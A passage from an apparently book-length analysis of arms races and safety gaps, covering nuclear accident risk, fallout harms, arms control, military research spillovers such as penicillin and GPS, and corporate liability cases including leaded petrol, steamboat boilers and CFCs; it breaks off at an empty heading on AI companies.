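The optimists can reply that the officer did stop the aircraft, the switch at Goldsboro did hold, and several safeguards exist precisely because one of them may fail. Eighty years without an accidental detonation is surely some evidence that they work. It is possible to work out roughly how much. If the chance of a detonation were the same every year and each year were independent, the chance of 80 clean years would be:

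| Annual chance of an accidental detonation | Chance of 80 clean years |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

So the clean record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10 per cent, but it is almost useless for telling whether the risk met the official standard of one in a million or was a thousand times higher. When officials cited the record in the mid-1970s, it covered only about 30 years. Even if the annual risk had been 9.5 per cent, there would have been a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record over that period.

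The real risk varied, and was probably much lower in some decades than in others. This makes the close calls more informative than the total. When investigators find that a crash defeated all but one of a bomb's safeguards, they learn something they could not have learned from another uneventful year.

### Harm at home

Governments' deliberate nuclear explosions did hurt people in their own countries. The United States tested about a hundred weapons above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. Radioactive iodine from the tests drifted across the country and settled on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Estimates based on the National Cancer Institute's 1997 study suggest that the iodine would eventually cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer, with a central figure of 49,000. The range is wide because the doses people received 40 years earlier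 are uncertain. Most people survive this cancer.

The arms race explains why the government tested so often and why it wanted a site close to its laboratories, but not why it failed to protect children. The radioactive iodine that fallout left in milk loses half its strength every eight days, so less than one per cent remains after eight weeks. Parents could have avoided most of the danger by switching to powdered milk for a while, which would not have delayed any tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons and also had to protect the public from them, did give advance warning to makers of photographic film, because fallout was spoiling their products. Kodak had complained and threatened to sue, but families who didn't know they were at risk couldn't do the same.

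The government's radiation experiments show the same weakness. In 1995, an advisory committee appointed by President Clinton reported on about 4,000 experiments that federal agencies had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer that probably did no harm. But between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the weapons programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, nearly all without anything like informed consent. The doctors wanted to learn how much plutonium the programme's workers could safely absorb. The hurry to make bombs made that question urgent, but asking the patients for consent would have taken only an afternoon. In a 1947 memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered secrecy for human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", reasons unrelated to Soviet spying.

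Some of the harm followed directly from the race. In December 1949, three months after Americans learned of the first Soviet atomic test, staff at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released several thousand curies of radioactive iodine into the air. They wanted to find out how to detect Soviet plutonium production from a distance. People living downwind learned of the release in 1986.

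The Soviet Union's worst accident of the period happened at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, which the country's leaders had built at great speed to match the American bomb. In its early years the plant poured radioactive waste into a river from which villagers drew water. In September 1957 the cooling failed on a waste tank and the tank exploded. The disaster is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because Mayak was in a closed city that did not appear on maps. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people, but many stayed in contaminated villages for months first, and the government did not publicly admit what had happened until 1989. Haste helps to explain the tank's failure, but officials could deny the accident for so long only because the country lacked a free press, independent courts and contested elections.

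The United States is still paying for its haste in building nuclear weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has in recent years reported that the Energy Department faces more than $500 billion in future environmental costs, mostly from nuclear weapons production. At Hanford alone, 177 underground tanks hold about 200 million litres of waste, and dozens of them have probably leaked. Wartime engineers built the first tanks as a temporary measure, a defensible choice in 1943, but their successors kept adding waste to ageing tanks for decades. The weapons plants also claimed to be exempt from ordinary hazardous waste law until a federal court ruled against them in 1984. If the plants had been accountable to the people living nearby, they would have spent money on the problem sooner, even during the arms race.

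### Agreements that held, and one that did not

Anger about fallout helped produce the first important limit on the race. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation finds that average worldwide exposure to fallout peaked that year and then fell steeply. France and China did not sign, and they tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

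The treaty held because cheating was easy to detect and complying meant giving up little. Aircraft and ground stations could detect an atmospheric test from thousands of kilometres away, so neither side had to admit inspectors. The negotiators had also wanted to ban underground tests, but these were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Both superpowers therefore kept testing underground, and the United States conducted most of its tests after signing. The treaty narrowed the safety gap but did little to slow the race.

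Governments found it harder to stop other states from joining the race. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear materials in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. States that already had the bomb promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but without a deadline. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

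That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the exchange of civilian technology for restraint probably deserves only a modest share of the credit. Civilian reactors and fuel plants can also bring a country closer to a bomb. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Robichaud gives more weight to what followed that test. The superpowers promised to protect allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, exporters tightened their controls, and states that cheated came to face sanctions or even air strikes. He thinks the growing belief that respectable states do not build nuclear weapons may have mattered most. The effect of that belief is hard to separate from the other causes, since a state under American protection risks little by disapproving of the bomb.

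Inspections had serious limits. States declared which sites the inspectors could visit, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while belonging to the treaty. The inspectors later gained wider powers, but only in states that accepted them. The treaty did even less to restrain the superpowers. They worked together to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons but had no intention of ending their own arms race, and they still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

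The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, went further in its terms, banning a whole class of weapons for everyone. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The United States gave up little by doing so, because it had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and it did not want poorer countries to copy a cheap alternative. But the convention provided for no inspections, and work on biological weapons is much easier to hide than a nuclear test. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

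In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site on a single day. President Boris Yeltsin had by then admitted that the military was responsible.

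In the models of mutual restraint, rivals slow down together only if each will soon discover that the other has cheated. The test ban met that condition, but the biological weapons ban did not, because it had no inspections. The Americans therefore also had no good way to prove they had kept their word. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the former weapons sites in the United States and found that the American programme had closed more than twenty years earlier.

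## Whether military research reaches civilians

The nuclear arms race contaminated land and milk, but military rivalry has also led governments to fund research that civilians value. Companies tend to fund too little basic research because of spillovers. Elected governments could make up the difference, but they are often reluctant to pay for work that may take decades to succeed. Fear of a rival can overcome that reluctance. During the Second World War and the Cold War, it led the American government to fund radar, jet propulsion, early computers and nuclear reactors on a scale that no company was likely to match. Civilians could then use the knowledge without paying for it again. If they gain enough from it, an arms race could narrow the welfare gap while widening the safety gap.

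How much they gain depends on how the results leave military hands. Penicillin did so within a few years, and satellite navigation took decades.

### Penicillin

In 1928 in London, Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould killed bacteria. In 1940 a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey showed that penicillin, the substance the mould produced, could cure infected mice. The team could produce only small amounts. Their first patient, a policeman, began to recover in February 1941 but died after the supply ran out. British drug companies were busy with war work, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States that summer.

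Researchers at a government farm laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, greatly increased the yield of penicillin. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of America's wartime research, persuaded drug companies to share results they would normally have kept secret. Government orders guaranteed the companies a buyer, so they could build large plants. The companies also learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of thousands of bottles. American output rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945. Ordinary pharmacies began to sell the drug in March 1945.

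Civilians benefited so quickly because they needed the same drug as the army. Penicillin cures a soldier's infected wound and a child's pneumonia, and the same factories could supply soldiers and civilians. Fleming and the Oxford team did the original research with civilian money, and military demand then sped up the move from the laboratory to mass production. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) lists synthetic penicillin among the agency's projects that failed despite early enthusiasm.

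### Satellite navigation

In October 1957 two physicists at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory worked out the orbit of Sputnik from the changing pitch of its radio signal. A colleague realised that the method also worked in reverse, so someone who knew a satellite's orbit could use its signal to find their own position. The US Navy paid for a system based on this idea, called Transit, so that submarines carrying nuclear missiles could tell where they were. It entered service in 1964, and civilian ships could use it from 1967.

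The laboratory began with an earlier military project. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development funded it to develop a fuse that would set off a shell near its target. The government kept the laboratory going after the war, and physicists there later invented something unrelated to fuses.

The Defense Department approved Transit's successor, the Global Positioning System (GPS), in 1973 and launched the first satellite in 1978. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan's administration then promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS for free once it was ready. The system became fully operational in 1995, but the military degraded the civilian signal to deny accurate positions to enemies. A civilian receiver could be wrong by 100 metres, enough to put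 a driver on the wrong street. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight.

GPS is nearly a pure public good, so a company would have struggled to charge for it, but the Defense Department had its own reasons to pay for the satellites. Civilians still didn't get an accurate signal until 27 years after the programme was approved, and for the last five of those years only government policy kept it from them.

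Military buyers can also keep new ideas out. According to the podcast episode *Making defence spending pay*, traditional contracts mostly go to the same firms. When the US Air Force instead asked firms what they could build, start-ups entered its competitions, produced more original patents and passed ideas on to the civilian economy.

### Three attempts to measure the benefit

Penicillin and GPS are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show what military research usually does for civilians. Economists have tried to find out by tracking research spending.

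Gross and Sampat collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents. Gross and Sampat divided the country into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and calculated the share of each cluster's 1941–48 patents that the OSRD had funded. Before 1940, clusters that later received a lot of this money were growing no faster than those that received little. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

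The best-known case is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the main radar laboratory. Patents in communications rose nearly thirtyfold there during the war, fell back afterwards, and by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war level. Gross and Sampat find that new firms started in or moved to the country's clusters, which kept growing without depending on further federal money. The wartime inventors and firms don't account for this later growth.

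The agency chose projects to win the war and gave little thought to later civilian demand, so it is less likely to have simply picked places about to boom. But the comparison can exaggerate the national benefit, because a funded county may attract inventors from elsewhere. Suppose two counties produce 100 patents each, and a military contract then draws engineers from the second to the first, leaving the first with 120 patents and the second with 90. The first now produces a third more than the second, but the total has risen by only 5 per cent. Gross and Sampat acknowledge this problem, and in the working paper behind the article they also compare countries. They find that by 1970 American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies had grown over 50 per cent more than foreign patenting. This suggests that the war changed what Americans invented as well as where, but it is weaker evidence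 that they invented more in total.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, ask whether public money displaces private research. This could happen if a company lets the government pay for work it would have done anyway, or if military projects draw scientists away from civilian ones. They use data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, so simply comparing industries would be misleading. They therefore rely on changes in defence research predicted from national military budgets, which tend to depend more on politics and wars than on any one industry's prospects.

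One study finds that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10 per cent, companies increase their own research by 5 to 6 per cent. Private research also rises in the same industry abroad. On average, defence money seems to attract private research, and that extra research raises productivity. But the economist Matt Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, points out that countries that spend more on defence research also tend to spend more on civilian research. Some of the apparent benefit of defence money may come from civilian money spent at the same time.

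Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025) studied the whole American economy in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They read the budget history of the five main agencies that fund research and identified 257 large changes in funding between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 that responded to recessions, inflation or similar short-term conditions, because those conditions could affect productivity directly. Then they tracked business productivity for 15 years after each remaining change.

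Government research outside defence has little effect on productivity for several years, but after eight to fifteen years productivity is clearly higher. The estimated return is between 140 and 210 per cent. A rough calculation shows why it is so high. The government's stock of non-defence research, meaning past spending less an allowance for knowledge that has gone out of date, has averaged 3.9 per cent of national income. Increasing that stock by 1 per cent therefore costs about 0.039 per cent of national income, and Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that it raises business output by about 0.06 per cent. An extra dollar of research thus produces roughly $1.50 of output a year (0.06 divided by 0.039) until the knowledge becomes obsolete.

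That is much higher than most estimates for research in general. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) cites a return of 67 per cent for all American research and 55 per cent for private research. Part of the difference may be real, because governments pay for more basic research, which benefits more people outside the organisation that does it. Still, one country over seven decades provides few independent observations, so the exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that the return is high.

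The estimates for defence research vary too much with the method to support a firm conclusion. In the main version of the analysis, productivity rises between two and eight years after an increase in defence research and then falls, though the fall could easily be due to chance.

### Why the findings can all be true

A county can gain patents, and an industry can gain private research, without a measurable rise in national productivity. Many patents are worth little, and some gains to one county or industry are losses to others. The results on private research differ less than they seem to. Fieldhouse and Mertens also find that private research rises after an increase in defence funding, by as much as 85 cents for each dollar of defence research after about five years, but in their data the gain later reverses.

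Whether military research reaches civilians also depends on the kind of research. Up to 66 cents of each extra dollar of defence funding goes to development, such as turning a design into a working missile, while up to 32 cents of each extra dollar of non-defence funding goes to basic research, and more of that money reaches universities. The military also classifies much of its work. Wartime contracts were unusual because they brought universities and firms into new fields, and peace soon removed many of the reasons for secrecy.

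Fieldhouse and Mertens may also miss some benefits because of when they occur. They follow each change in funding for 15 years, but GPS took 27 years to provide an accurate civilian signal. Their quarterly data start in 1948, too late for penicillin or radar. An inconclusive result is therefore compatible with a few very large benefits that came before 1948 or more than 15 years after the funding.

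Productivity also leaves out part of broad human welfare. If penicillin saves a retired person's life, business output per hour hardly changes. Productivity also leaves out many of the benefits of civilian medical research, so counting health would not necessarily favour military research.

### What the same money might have done

In the early 2020s, defence accounted for roughly half of the American government's research budget, about a sixth of South Korea's and about 4 per cent of the combined budgets of European Union governments. These shares are only approximately comparable, because countries draw the line between research and weapons development differently.

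If the United States moved $10 billion of its research stock from defence to civilian work, the lower estimated return of 140 per cent implies that annual output would eventually be $14 billion higher, minus whatever the defence research would have added, which nobody can measure well. The return would fall if the government moved much more, because it would run out of good projects. Defence research also exists to protect the country, so an impartial observer would have to count any wars it prevented or made worse.

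Moving scientists between military and civilian research is harder than moving money, and a physicist who spends ten years on missile guidance is unavailable to work on solar cells during that time. Over a longer period, funding can increase the number of scientists. Fieldhouse and Mertens studied increases in non-defence budgets and found that, about ten years later, the number of new doctorates in science and engineering was more than 1 per cent higher for every 1 per cent added to the government's research stock.

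Output figures don't measure whether research serves the people who need it most. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid for malaria treatments because malaria was disabling Allied troops, and civilians in the tropics also benefited. Armies have much less reason to study dementia or infant diseases. If scientists choose which diseases to work on according to military priorities, part of the welfare gap will remain no matter how freely they publish their results.

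### A submarine's reactor on land

Military needs can also determine the design that civilians inherit. In the late 1940s, engineers were considering many kinds of nuclear reactor. Captain Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's programme, wanted one that would fit inside a submarine and be ready soon. He chose a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Water slows neutrons over a short distance, so the core can be small. It also absorbs some of them, so the fuel has to be enriched to contain a larger share of the kind of uranium that splits easily. That would have been a serious drawback in most countries, but the United States already had enrichment plants from its bomb programme.

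The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. A second, *Seawolf*, cooled its reactor with liquid sodium instead of water, but the system leaked and the Navy replaced it with a water reactor. By then the government had cancelled a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier and asked Rickover to turn the work into a power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. Westinghouse, which built the reactors for *Nautilus* and Shippingport, then competed with General Electric to sell light-water power stations. In the 1960s both companies offered them at fixed prices that lost money but brought in orders.

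The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) that the head start of light-water reactors mattered more than the merits of their design. Companies learned from each station they built how to make the next one better, so rival designs fell further behind regardless of their potential. Light-water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors.

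Light water reactors might have become the standard design without the Navy. Electricity companies already understood steam, and the alternatives had problems. Sodium, the coolant in one competing design, burns on contact with water, and Britain's later gas-cooled reactors ran far over budget. But Canada has generated electricity for decades with reactors that use heavy water and need no enriched fuel, so light water was not the only workable choice. A fair comparison is hard because other designs had military origins too. Britain's first gas-cooled power station, which opened at Calder Hall in 1956, also made plutonium for bombs.

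A small core suits a submarine, but a power station has room for a larger one. Fuel continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops, and a compact core heats up quickly if its cooling fails. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had suggested water-cooled reactors for submarines, later worried about the safety of the much larger versions built for power stations. Loss of cooling melted fuel in light-water reactors at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. The alternatives carry their own risks, and the worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a different design, so it is impossible to say that the Navy's choice made nuclear power more dangerous overall. But the Navy was looking for a good submarine engine, and nobody first compared what the options would mean for families living near a power station.

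### Whether civilians would have got the money

Defenders of military research can reply that without the Navy's work on submarine reactors, there might have been no large reactor programme in the 1950s at all, rather than a better civilian one. More generally, money that a government does not spend on weapons research may go to tax cuts or pensions instead of civilian research.

US federal research spending has fallen from over 1.8 per cent of national income in the mid-1960s to 0.75 per cent, mostly because the government cut defence and space research as the Cold War eased. Congress did not redirect all of that money to civilian science. Fieldhouse and Mertens note that funding for health and basic research grew gradually but never had the urgency or scale of Cold War defence and space budgets. They also find little sign that increases in defence research take money from civilian agencies.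 The government's stock of non-defence research rises after such increases, perhaps because Congress funds both in response to the same fears.

Europe's experience suggests that civilian funding for satellite navigation would have come later than military funding did, if at all. The European Union built its own system, Galileo, under civilian control, but it began offering services only in December 2016, 21 years after GPS became fully operational. The EU had expected private investors to pay a large share, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and governments had to cover the cost. Even this civilian spending was partly meant to avoid depending on a signal that the American military could turn off.

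However, governments can respond to a rival in ways that benefit civilians without putting the military in charge. The United States created NASA as a civilian agency in 1958 because of Sputnik, and fear of the Soviet Union helped to fund it. NASA received the largest share of the non-defence funding increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, and productivity rose by about as much after its increases as after those at the other civilian agencies. NASA also has a programme for passing its technology on to companies, while the military often has reason to keep its own secret.

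## Why firms neglect harms that others bear

Races explain much of the neglect described so far, but even a firm with no rivals can leave a safety gap if it controls the precautions while other people bear part of the damage.

### What a firm leaves out

Suppose a firm can spend an amount x on precautions. The more it spends, the lower the chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Someone who counted everybody's costs equally would choose x to make this sum as small as possible:

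x + p(x)h

The firm minimises a different sum:

x + q·p(x)·min(h, A)

Here q is the chance that somebody makes the firm pay after an accident, and A is the value of its assets. The last term, min(h, A), is the smaller of h and A, because a firm can't pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies how this limit affects the care people take. A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay all it owes.

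If a $40 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it prevents an expected $50 million of harm and is worth buying. But if the firm has only an even chance of having to pay for the accident, the precaution saves it an expected $25 million. If the firm also has only $3 billion in assets, the saving drops to $7.5 million, less than a fifth of the precaution's cost.

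Courts could double the damages to make up for the half of all cases that escape liability. But a firm would need $16 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. A firm with $3 billion would still save only $7.5 million in expected damages by taking it. Delay reduces the incentive further. If the victims fall ill 30 years later and the firm discounts future costs at 7 per cent a year, that $7.5 million is worth about $1 million today.

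A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes may also sell products whose expected harm exceeds their value. Without the precaution, the expected harm in the example is $100 million, but the firm expects to pay only $15 million of it. It would therefore sell a product worth $20 million to itself and its customers together. Shavell (2005) treats this as a separate problem from carelessness, because a firm can take reasonable care over an activity that it should have avoided.

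### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors (GM), led by Thomas Midgley, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment and wastes power. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005), they already knew of other additives, some technically better. But the lead needed to treat a gallon of fuel cost a cent, and in 1923 Midgley calculated that the business could bring in about $36 million a year. When the US Public Health Service asked whether the fuel might be a "serious menace to public health", Midgley replied that GM had considered the problem seriously but had no experimental data, and sales began in February 1923.

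Workers were the first to die. By the autumn of 1924, seven had died at plants belonging to GM and the chemical company DuPont, and nobody outside the business had connected the deaths. In September, DuPont engineers visited Standard Oil's new plant in Bayway, New Jersey, and found the safety precautions "grossly inadequate". The next month, workers there began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week.

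New Jersey closed the plant and, like New York City and Philadelphia, banned sales of leaded petrol. In the formula, q was low while the deaths were scattered and rose sharply once they happened together. Even then, q was still below one, since a grand jury investigated Bayway but brought no charges.

In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. *The New York Times* covered the speech, which *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes at length. A month later the Public Health Service held a conference in Washington for more than 100 people from industry and public health. Frank Howard of Standard Oil told them that the industry should not give up "a gift from heaven" because of a possible hazard.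 Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, claimed that there was no substitute for lead in most petrol. The organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but dropped that part of the programme at the last minute and closed the conference after one day.

GM's own research contradicted Kettering. His staff had studied ethyl alcohol since 1916, and Midgley called it "the fuel of the future" in internal memos. Petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent alcohol resisted knocking as well as leaded petrol, and drivers in about two dozen other countries already used such blends. Standard Oil also sold a benzene blend so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with leaded petrol.

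Without lead, society would have had to pay extra to prevent knock some other way, but the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, would have lost its whole business. How much society would have paid is uncertain. Ford put the price of alcohol, one alternative, at 10 to 20 cents a gallon, but Ford was GM's competitor, and nobody had tried to supply the entire country. Benzene, another alternative, is also poisonous. There is good evidence that drivers could have done without lead, but weaker evidence about how cheaply they could have done so.

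The industry also paid for much of the science. GM funded animal tests at the US Bureau of Mines under a contract that gave the company control over the results and their release. Henderson had turned down an offer to study the additive for GM because he wanted more freedom. After the conference, the Public Health Service appointed six medical experts, who had about seven months to reach a conclusion. They examined garage and filling-station workers and found some damage to blood cells but no obvious poisoning. For the general public, they relied on a test from Ethyl's laboratory in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause disease and asked for the research to continue.

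Independent research then stalled for 40 years. Robert Kehoe, a University of Cincinnati professor who took industry money and was also Ethyl's medical director, did most of the research. Kehoe held that lead did no harm below a threshold, and doctors used his figure for adults, 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, until 1980. For the public, q was close to zero because nobody could trace one child's poor school results to one company's petrol, and hardly any of these children counted as ill by the accepted standard.

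Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, upset this arrangement by accident. He was measuring lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth when he realised that lead from everyday sources was contaminating his samples. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He lost his research funding, and oil industry members of an advisory board pressed his dean to dismiss him.

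The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on lead in petrol on health grounds in February 1972, arguing that the law did not require irrefutable evidence. Its officials struggled to find scientists who would support them publicly, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*. But carmakers' interests were changing. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins converters, so the companies that had once promoted leaded petrol now needed unleaded. GM had also sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. The EPA required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from 1974, and the average lead content of petrol fell from about 2.2 grams a gallon before 1970 to less than 0.1 gram in 1987, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*. Europe had banned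 leaded petrol by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the first warnings, though some propeller aircraft still use it.

In 1970, American petrol contained about 196,000 tonnes of lead, nearly a kilogram for each resident. Type Investigations (2000) cites a 1985 EPA estimate that as many as 5,000 Americans a year had been dying of heart disease caused by lead, and reports that average blood lead later fell by more than 75 per cent. A 2022 study by the sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that lead had cut the intelligence of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person. Worldwide, the United Nations Environment Programme credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. These totals come from statistical links between lead and health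 across whole populations, so they could be wrong by a wide margin. But compensation for even a small fraction of the harm would have been more than Ethyl could pay, so A would have limited what victims received even if a court had raised q to one. By the time the evidence was strong, Ethyl's original owners had been gone for years.

### Steamboat boilers

Leaded petrol hurt people slowly and at a distance. Steamboat owners took too little care even though their boilers killed passengers and crew on the spot and everyone knew which boat had caused the deaths.

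Part of the trouble was that few people understood why boilers exploded. Engineers on America's western rivers served apprenticeships as short as three months, and many people believed that water inside a boiler could turn into hydrogen and explode. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The government then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, probably the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 its team ran experiments, some of which blew up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden jump in pressure. No single owner had much reason to pay for this research, since every other owner could use the results for free. Few did at first, because the institute printed only 500 copies of the report besides the version in its journal.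 A government report that included long extracts from it reached 10,000 copies in 1849.

Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which should have helped victims prove fault. But *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) finds that victims brought few lawsuits, partly because a typical owner was too poor to be worth suing. The law also required inspections without saying what inspectors should look for, and inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 fees that owners paid them.

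The law of 1852 instead put the government in charge of inspections. Inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure, and they could refuse a licence to engineers and pilots. Each boat needed a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. Owners needed papers to carry passengers, even if they expected never to pay damages. Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which improved the owners' legal position, but their boilers still became safer.

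Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers, along with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying them produces these totals:

| Years | Boiler explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 25 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 7.7 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 10 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2.8 |

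The death rate also fell by two-thirds after the weak 1838 law, but Congress acted in an exceptionally bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway, and travel had been getting safer since the 1820s. Once Langlois and colleagues allow for that trend and for the age and crowding of the boats, they find no detectable effect from the 1838 law. They do find one from the 1852 law. Explosions per mile in 1853 were less than a quarter of the level projected from earlier years, and in 1860 they were still only a little over half the projected level.

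The estimate could overstate how much the 1852 law helped. Better gauges and stronger boiler ends came into use at about the same time, as did the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was at the dock. Thirty-six years of data can't fully separate the effects of these improvements from those of the inspections. Still, some owners wanted the stricter system. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have let them stop hiring cheap, unqualified engineers without losing out to owners who kept hiring them.

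### Chemicals and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which also came out of GM's laboratories in the 1920s, were cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Legal liability couldn't work here, because a person with skin cancer can't show that ozone loss caused it, let alone whose CFCs were responsible, and the possible harm far exceeded any producer's assets.

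DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, and meanwhile argued against regulation. Consumers acted first, and in 1975 the company behind Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans. Others followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States then banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. This left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation for more than a decade.

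DuPont had found possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, and Dialogue Earth reports that the company patented a way to make one of them in 1980. But the substitutes cost more, and customers would not switch while CFCs remained on sale. When new estimates in the early 1980s suggested that ozone loss would be small, DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes.

DuPont had opposed limits on CFCs but began to support them in 1986. British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, DuPont's own scientists had calculated that growing production would deplete ozone, and company officials expected strict American rules if they did nothing. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that profit also mattered. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with better margins and fewer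 competitors. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes and bind European producers too. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because CFCs were a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

In the formula, x is the precaution's cost to the firm minus any gains. If a rule in the earlier example applied to everyone and let the firm recover $35 million of its $40 million cost through higher prices, x would be $5 million. Even a firm with few assets and a 50% chance of escaping liability would then take the precaution, because the $7.5 million it expects to save exceeds the net cost.

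In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, a DuPont representative named Glas instead attributed each change of policy to the best available science. Science clearly mattered. In March 1988, within a week of a report that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company decided to stop making CFCs. But it had backed international limits in 1986, while scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole, so it did not simply wait for proof. It also had not backed limits in the 1970s, when the theory that CFCs destroy ozone was already plausible and CFCs were more profitable.

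Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve production of ozone-depleting substances by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out production completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The treaty has since ended 99 per cent of the world's production of these substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

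DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, instead of waiting for its CFC substitutes, and Congress taxed the extra profits on CFCs. Some of the substitutes were also strong greenhouse gases. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that climate policy can follow the same path, because the costs of cutting emissions fall heavily on particular industries. A few large companies could profit from protecting the ozone layer by selling replacements for CFCs, but most harmful products have no such replacement.

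### AI companies and their customers

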